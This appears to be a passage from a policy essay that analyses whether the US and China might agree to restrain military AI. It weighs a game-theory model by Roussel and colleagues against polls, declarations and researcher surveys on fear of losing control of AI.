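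In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving" that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field, and that researchers needed to leave the "default path". VOA's account of the essay doesn't mention any offer from him that Meta would stop if its rivals did. Such an offer would have given other companies much better evidence of whether Meta thinks it is in an assurance game.

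### Whether fear of losing control is growing

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising and that a moratorium may therefore be closer than most people assume. They cite the two appeals of 2023, Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in May 2024. They also cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Both the United States and China signed it, so each government knows that the other has publicly expressed these concerns.

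Almost all of these events happened within about 14 months, and they are not repeated measurements. Trump has since revoked Biden's order, in January 2025, and the US administration that signed at Bletchley is no longer in office.

The polls are not much better evidence of a trend. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In the March 2025 YouGov poll mentioned earlier, the figure was 37%. The questions may have differed, so this doesn't prove that fear fell, but it doesn't show a rise either. The 2026 polls by Pew and America's New Majority Project don't settle the matter, because each was taken only once and neither included a question about how bad it would be to lose control.

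In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unlimited growth of data centres, but people object to data centres partly because of noise and pollution. American politics could therefore turn sharply against the AI industry without anyone becoming more afraid of an AI takeover.

Polls about worry also measure something different from C, the cost of a catastrophe in Roussel and colleagues' model. Most people already think human extinction would be extremely bad, so if they become more worried, it is probably because they think it has become more likely. A higher perceived chance of takeover would favour restraint, as a higher C would.

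AI researchers have at least given their estimates as probabilities. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk in their model partly on a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters as bad as extinction. That 10% is close to the 10.7% risk at which the prisoner's dilemma ended in the earlier examples, so the field is divided at roughly the level of risk where the game changes. But the researchers were asked about AI in general over the long run. The danger from putting one existing system in charge of one war could be much lower, or higher if it were rushed.

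Presidents and generals will decide whether to enlist an AI, not researchers or voters, and each side has to guess what the other's leaders think. Beijing can study American opinion more easily than Washington can study Chinese opinion. Chinese officials can read American polls, election results and hostile essays by company executives, and judge how much pressure a president is under to hold back. Washington has to rely much more on official statements and spies, and a poll of the Chinese public would reveal little about leaders who don't face competitive elections. Each government has its own belief about the cost and may not know the other's, a case that Roussel and colleagues leave for future work.

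The existing trust seems to be largely personal. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has about two years left in the White House. An oral understanding between the two men gives Xi little reason to expect restraint from the next president, who will probably have a much more capable AI to enlist.
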